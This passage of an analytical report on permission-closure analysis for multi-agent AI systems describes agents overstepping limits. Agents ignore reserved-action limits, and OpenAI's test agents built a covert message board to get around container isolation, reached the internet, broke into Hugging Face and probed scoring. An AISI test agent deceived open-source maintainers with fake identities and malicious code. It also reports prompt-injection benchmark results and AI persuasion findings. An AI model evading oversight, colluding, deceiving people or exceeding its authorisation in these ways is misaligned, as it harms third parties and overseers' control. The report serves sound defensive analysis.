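| Three-level tree | 19.8% | 98.6% | 50.5% | 3.5% |

Four of the models kept the user's limit through delegation at least 96% of the time on average. GPT-5.6 Sol kept it in only 37% to 63% of tasks, depending on the arrangement, and 92% of its losses occurred at the first handover, when the leading agent restated the task. Even so, Sol carried out a reserved action in at most 1.5% of tasks, so losing the limit often did not lead to a harmful action.

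Trees completed more work than groups of peers but carried out far more reserved actions. The three-level tree has as many workers as the group of eight peers, so the number of workers does not explain this. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the layer of supervisors, which restates the user's request before it reaches any agent with tools. They acknowledge that deeper trees also involve more handovers and tool calls, so depth itself may not be the cause.

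Lost limits explain only some of the reserved actions that agents carried out. In the three-level tree, Qwen3.7 Plus carried out a reserved action in 33.5% of tasks, but its agents lost the limit in only 1.3%. By the study's measure, an agent therefore broke a limit that had reached it intact in at least 32% of tasks. A language model judged whether limits were lost, and it missed about one in six losses when compared with human judgements, far too few to explain the gap. Perhaps some workers treated a supervisor's assignment as the approval they were supposed to wait for.

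When Sol led workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the trees carried out a reserved action in 24.9% of tasks on average, compared with 1.0% for all-Sol trees and 9.4% for all-Nano trees. Xu and colleagues suggest that Sol drops the limit when it leads but holds back when it acts itself, while Nano does not hold back. An operator who tested only Sol would not discover the higher rate in mixed trees.

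The results for Sol may be less precise than the others. All its percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would be very unlikely with 600 tasks and suggests that Sol was tested on only 200. The study covers only simulated office work, so the rates may not apply to coding agents.

Like other tests of behaviour, these rates do not change the closure, which includes every reserved action that the available tools can perform.

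### Who decides how much to narrow

Xu and colleagues also tested two defences. In both, a separate agent first reads the user's request and writes a policy that marks each tool as usable now, usable after approval or unusable.

- With the Source defence, a checking program compares every tool call with this original policy.
- With the Chain defence, each agent passes the policy to the next and may make it stricter but never looser. The program checks a call against the version that reached the agent making it.

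Chain works like a narrowed credential, and it prevented every reserved action. But the delegating agents made the policy much too strict. Chain blocked up to 54.5% of the required calls that agents attempted, and task completion fell by up to 36.3 percentage points. Source blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and changed completion by at most 4.5 points. It reduced reserved actions in all six model configurations but did not eliminate them. In the main tests, every confirmation request was approved automatically, so a user who refused some requests might have prevented more reserved actions.

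A credential that can only be narrowed is safe no matter which agent narrows it, but the recipient can do the work only if that agent knows what access the work will need. Source avoids this problem because the delegating agents cannot influence the policy.

### Checking each request against earlier ones

An agent may be allowed to read confidential documents and to send outside email, but not to send those documents out. Checking each action separately would allow both steps. The Agentic Principal Chain, the system in *Bounded Agents*, therefore keeps a record of the session, which is one run of a task that may involve several agents.

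Each agent has a scope S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions that the operator forbids. When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the sender's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The recipient can do only what both scopes allow, and it must obey the prohibitions in both. In the Slack example, the settings agent could not uninstall anything for the text-message agent, because the text-message agent isn't allowed to do so itself.

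This closes the gap that narrowed credentials leave, but it broadens the orchestrator's own scope, because the orchestrator must now have every right that its specialists need for the task. The system must also recognise the message as a delegation. If the settings agent opened a new session for each request, it would start each one with its full scope and an empty record.

The record lists the types of action that the agents in the session have taken so far. Before each new action, the system checks whether it would complete a forbidden combination:

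1. The orchestrator reads a confidential document, and the system records "read confidential data".
2. A sub-agent writes a summary, and the system adds "write" to the record.
3. The sub-agent tries to email the summary to an outside address. The operator has forbidden reading confidential data and sending to outsiders in the same session, so the system refuses.

The operator can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading, writing to a file and then sending the file to a colleague.

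Muruaga calls this "composition closure". Like the closure in the five-step method, the record only grows during a session. The persistence assumption is safe here because later events can't change what an agent has already done. But unlike an ordinary closure, which contains everything the agents could do, the record contains only what they have done. An agent that has read nothing confidential can therefore still send outside email, even though an ordinary closure would already include the leak.

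Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if three conditions hold. The list of forbidden pairs must include at least one necessary pair of actions for each forbidden outcome, the system must check requests one at a time, and the list must stay the same throughout the session. Under these conditions, when an agent requests the action that would complete a forbidden pair, the other action is already on record, so the system refuses. If two agents made requests at the same moment, each check might miss the other request.

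The main practical difficulty is completing the list of action combinations. In one benchmark, removing a single pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. Before the run, an analyst could look for missing combinations by computing a closure and finding the minimal sets of actions that lead to each forbidden outcome.

### What the tests found

Muruaga counts 3,154 test instances. Several groups come from public benchmarks in which outside text tries to make an agent do something harmful.

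| Tests | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains of two to eight steps | 99 | Every decision was as expected |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | All 544 data thefts failed; 60.4% of the 510 direct harms succeeded |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | All 200 disruptive attacks and 140 of 200 stealthy ones failed |
| AgentDojo, effect on users' tasks | 949 | Agents completed users' tasks less often |
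| AgentDojo, with the attacker's tool call inserted | 609 | 18 attacks succeeded |
| Muruaga's own test variants | 43 | 23 of the 24 attacks failed |

The two AgentDojo groups overlap, so there are fewer than 3,154 separate cases. In the group of 609, the test program inserted the harmful call itself, so the result did not depend on whether the model would have resisted. No attack that tried to send data out succeeded.

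Forbidding combinations of actions does not prevent the direct harms in InjecAgent, because each needs only one action that the agent has permission to take. Among Muruaga's own attack variants, the one that succeeded read the data in one session and sent it in another, where the record was empty.

Muruaga timed the checks on an otherwise mostly idle laptop. The median decision took about 0.05 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 0.24 milliseconds. These figures exclude the model, the network and any remote storage, but they suggest that the checks alone would rarely slow an agent down noticeably.

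The loss of useful work is a bigger cost. Each of the 949 AgentDojo instances pairs a user's ordinary task with a planted attack. Muruaga measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task in two settings:

- In the strict setting, the system refused every action that needed a person's approval. Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points.
- In the interactive setting, the tests simulated a person's approval whenever its absence was the only reason for refusal. Completion fell by 8.6 points.

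Completion, weighted by the number of instances, was about 84% without the system, 70% in the strict setting and 76% in the interactive one. In the strict setting, completion fell by 18.8 points for banking tasks but by only 4.0 for travel tasks.

Part of this loss may come from the forbidden pairs of actions, which ignore order. An agent that has sent an outside email cannot then read a confidential document, even though the email could not have contained anything from it. An operator could avoid this by forbidding only the harmful order. The system also lets operators make an exception when the user's declared task requires both actions, but a careless exception would reopen the route for an attacker.

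### Deriving what the user has authorised

Users also change their instructions partway through a task. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that tracks what a user has authorised as those instructions change. Its nodes are permissions and limits from the user, facts from trusted sources, and consequences that follow from them. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first.

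Suppose a user asks an agent to book flights for two passengers, A and B, at no more than $100 each, and then changes B's travel date. The program cancels the approval of B's old date and everything that depended on it, including the choice of flight. A's booking stays approved. If B's new flight costs $120, the program asks the user to raise only B's limit.

Before the agent changes anything, the program traces the proposed action back to all the nodes it depends on, which Wang and colleagues call its dependency closure. It then authorises the action if nothing is missing, blocks it if it breaks a business rule that the user cannot override, or requests only the missing facts or approvals. For example, paying a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate would lose the user $152, so the program asks the user to approve that loss. Wang and colleagues report that this made actions safer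 and helped agents complete more tasks in airline and retail simulations with three models.

Despite the similar name, this closure differs from the one in the five-step method, which works forwards from an agent's abilities to everything the agent could bring about. Wang and colleagues work backwards from one proposed action to the permissions that would justify it. Raising B's price limit changes what the user has authorised, but an agent with an unrestricted booking tool could have bought the $120 ticket even under the old limit.

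An analyst can use the two together to find the outcomes that need a control, which are those the agent can reach but the user has not authorised. The control has to cover the agent that finally acts. In the Slack example, a program that checked only the text-message agent's tool calls would detect it reading a message, as the user asked, but not the settings agent's call to the uninstall tool.

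## The incidents of July 2026: unlisted channels and people as recipients

A control on delegation covers only the routes its designer expects agents to use. In July 2026, agents in two cybersecurity tests used routes that the testers had not expected. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a store of software packages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, agents used ordinary internet access to pressure strangers. Both cases are relevant to the method's first step, which is to list every channel and whoever is at the other end.

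### A package store used as a message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a target program. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI explains that each agent worked in its own container, an environment with separate files and commands. The agents had no direct internet connection and installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally so that containers would not have to contact public sources.

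The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board inside Artifactory between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

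In July, according to METR, agents needed only the ordinary permission to install packages to post messages in the store. Artifactory did not separate its users' activity, so an agent could see what others were fetching and leave text where they would find it. OpenAI traced the practice to training runs in May, when agents shared one login for the store. An agent that needed a missing file left the note "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", and others began leaving notes too.

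| Implied by the intended design | What the agents used |
|---|---|
| Agents in separate containers cannot communicate | Text left in the shared package store |
| Agents reach the internet only where a test allows it | Flaws in the store, which had its own route to the internet |
| Agents have no accounts with outside services | Login details that users of those services had left exposed online |
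| One test run does not affect the next | Files, including key material, that earlier agents had left in the store |

### What a closure would have missed

In a simplified model, an analyst working from the intended design would give each agent two abilities, running commands in its container and installing packages. The only rule would be that installing packages gives software. The closure has three items and includes neither other agents nor the internet. Five more rules describe what was actually possible:

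1. Installing packages gives a way to leave notes for other agents.
2. Installing packages gives internet access, through flaws in the store.
3. Notes to other agents give their findings and their help.
4. Internet access gives exposed login details for Hugging Face.
5. Internet access and login details together give access to Hugging Face accounts.

The closure now has eight items. Only rule 3 is behavioural, and leaving it out removes one item, the other agents' findings and help.

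An analyst could have written rule 1 in advance. It is Bishop and Snyder's post rule, in which one party writes to a place that another can read. The entry "can install packages" describes the store's purpose, but the analyst also needs to know what each user can write there and who can read it.

Rule 2 is harder, because some of the flaws were unknown until agents found them. A topological bound would still have included internet access, because the agents could reach the store and the store could reach the internet. Unless the analyst can show that the store will only ever deliver packages, internet access is a "maybe". OpenAI similarly concluded that cutting off direct internet access is not enough when shared services may provide "transitive paths" to the outside. For high-risk work, it has banned both direct and indirect access, apart from a controlled service that supplies cached web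 content. But a topological bound flags almost every agent that uses a shared service, including many that will never misuse one.

OpenAI's first repair closed particular routes, but agents could still pass messages to one another. Agents had taken control of the store in late June, and their heavy use made it unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI then removed the shared login from new work, blocked the weak points it knew about and restricted requests to the store. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and a day later agents were leaving messages in folder names. They could still see one another's activity in the store, so they only needed a new way to write.

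One team had already seen an agent using the board in late May. Responders noticed it again on 27 June, when on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the board was. Finding an unlisted channel therefore helps only if someone adds it to the analysis and recomputes the closure.

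The eight-item closure also understates the board's importance, because it lists Hugging Face accounts as reachable by an agent working alone. In practice, one agent found 14 sets of login details on 10 July and posted them for the others. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

One of these milestones needed two agents. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot watch what the scoring program does next. Some agents left behind automatic programs that sent this information to the board, where agents still running could read it. The rule requires all its conditions to hold, and different agents meet them, so checking each agent separately would miss the outcome, as in Spera's theorem.

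METR's figures are approximate because some messages were missing from the data and the investigators relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says it marked any important removals. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The closure is the same in both cases, but the difference affects any prediction of which requests other agents will agree to.

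### Recipients that influence one another

METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them soon joined the attack. This rate should not be expected of agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and these 533 were already using an unauthorised board.

The agents also had a lot in common. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved, so most participants were probably stuck. They read the same messages, and many ran on the same internal research model. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. Their incentives were similar too. An agent that could not solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating,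 according to an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news report, describes the analysis based on an October article in Fortune.

Shared causes like these make it misleading to treat each agent's chance of joining as independent. If each of 533 agents independently has a 10% chance of joining, about 53 will join on average, and there is practically no chance that nearly all of them will. If instead there is a 10% chance that the group settles on a plan that everyone follows, and otherwise nobody joins, the average is still about 53, but all 533 join one time in ten.

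Agents also passed requests on. METR estimates that one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Other agents looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments likely to ruin those agents' own tasks.

### A maintainer who refused

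AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated computer networks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

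AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. AISI knew the agents could use the internet but had not anticipated that they would use it to target real people.

Willison (2026), a blogger who quotes AISI's technical report, describes the most serious case in more detail. The agent found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It proposed a change containing malicious code and emailed both maintainers under invented names. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then posted support from a second account posing as an independent reviewer, and timed the post so that the two accounts would not look coordinated.

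A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI could not establish whether or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Despite this refusal, an analyst should not assume that maintainers will always refuse such requests. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A person can also help an agent without agreeing to anything. The suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment to examine it, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The isolation limited the damage, but the analyst should still record the rule that publishing code can lead to running it on the computers of people who investigate it.

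The second account creates a problem for any control that counts participants. If a project required approval from one outside reviewer, an agent with two accounts could both propose and approve a change. AuthorityLens would score this control as requiring two principals, although one is enough. If an agent can open accounts, the analyst should therefore assume it can produce endorsements from unverified accounts on its own.

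The internet connection also let agents communicate across test runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, inviting other agents to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents communicated through a store inside the company, but these agents needed only a public website where one could post and another could search.

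### Between nobody and anybody

The closure omits routes that sometimes work if the analyst assumes that nobody complies with an agent's requests. If the analyst instead assumes that anybody may comply, an agent that can email a company's 200 employees can open every file and make every payment that any of them can. Those employees can ask other people for help, so the closure soon includes almost everything. It is still a valid over-approximation, but it no longer helps an operator decide what to fix.

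The analyst can instead give a behavioural rule a probability. If each request has a chance p of succeeding and the requests are independent, the chance that at least one of n requests succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, the chance that a single request succeeds, is 5%. With 10 requests, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with 50 it is about 92%. A route that is unlikely to work on a single request can therefore be close to certain to work for an agent that keeps asking.

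These figures depend heavily on the requests being independent, which is doubtful for several reasons. Each constructed case below keeps the 5% chance for a first request but changes how later requests relate to it.

- Same person: one person in 20 always agrees and the rest never do. The agent keeps asking one person, so repetition achieves nothing.
- Same story: the agent tells everyone the same story. It is equally likely to be a weak one, which persuades 1% of people, or a strong one, which persuades 9%.
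- Public warning: each request also has a 10% chance of leading someone to warn everyone else, after which nobody agrees.

| Requests | Independent | Same person | Same story | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 35% | 27% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% | 69% | 33% |

In the last case, the chance cannot exceed one in three, because a warning is twice as likely as a success. The AISI incident resembles this case because the member of the public posted the warning where the maintainers could see it.

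Dependence can also make later requests more likely to succeed. The agent tried to achieve this with its second account, which was meant to make it look as if someone else had already checked the code. Tiredness may have the same effect, which would fit Anthropic's study of Claude Code, where the refusal rate was lower late in a session.

### How persuasive the agent is

The 5% in these examples is invented, and the real figure should depend partly on who is asking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. They competed for cash prizes, and some had hours of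 practice.

In the first two experiments, AI moved people's attitudes by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with a control conversation. The elite debaters moved them 6.0 points less than the AI did. After coaching that included practice against the AI, the gap was 4.1 points. In the third experiment, AI beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

The fourth experiment measured an action, which was how much of a £1 bonus people gave to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

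None of these numbers can replace the 5%, because giving a few pence to a well-known charity is very different from approving suspicious code. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, whereas a maintainer can ignore an email. Still, the study suggests that a rate measured with human persuaders may be too low for an AI agent that can hold a conversation.

The channel also affects how persuasive an AI is. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and this number predicted persuasion well whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were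 also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied. An approver who tests the proposed change is therefore better protected than one who weighs the agent's arguments for it.

Hackenburg and colleagues added a follow-up in a November 2026 version of the paper. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This fading matters a great deal for political campaigns. It matters much less for approvals because they take effect at once, and a maintainer who has second thoughts a month later may already have released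 the code.

An operator could limit the number of requests an agent makes. If each independent request had a 5% chance of success, the limit would have to be two to keep the overall chance below 10%. It would also have to count requests made under every name the agent uses, and the agent in AISI's test used two accounts and several invented people. AISI is instead building finer controls on which parts of the internet its agents can reach during these tests. An agent that can download approved tools but cannot post, send email or open accounts has no way to ask a stranger for anything, so the analyst can remove the behavioural rule without estimating how people would respond.
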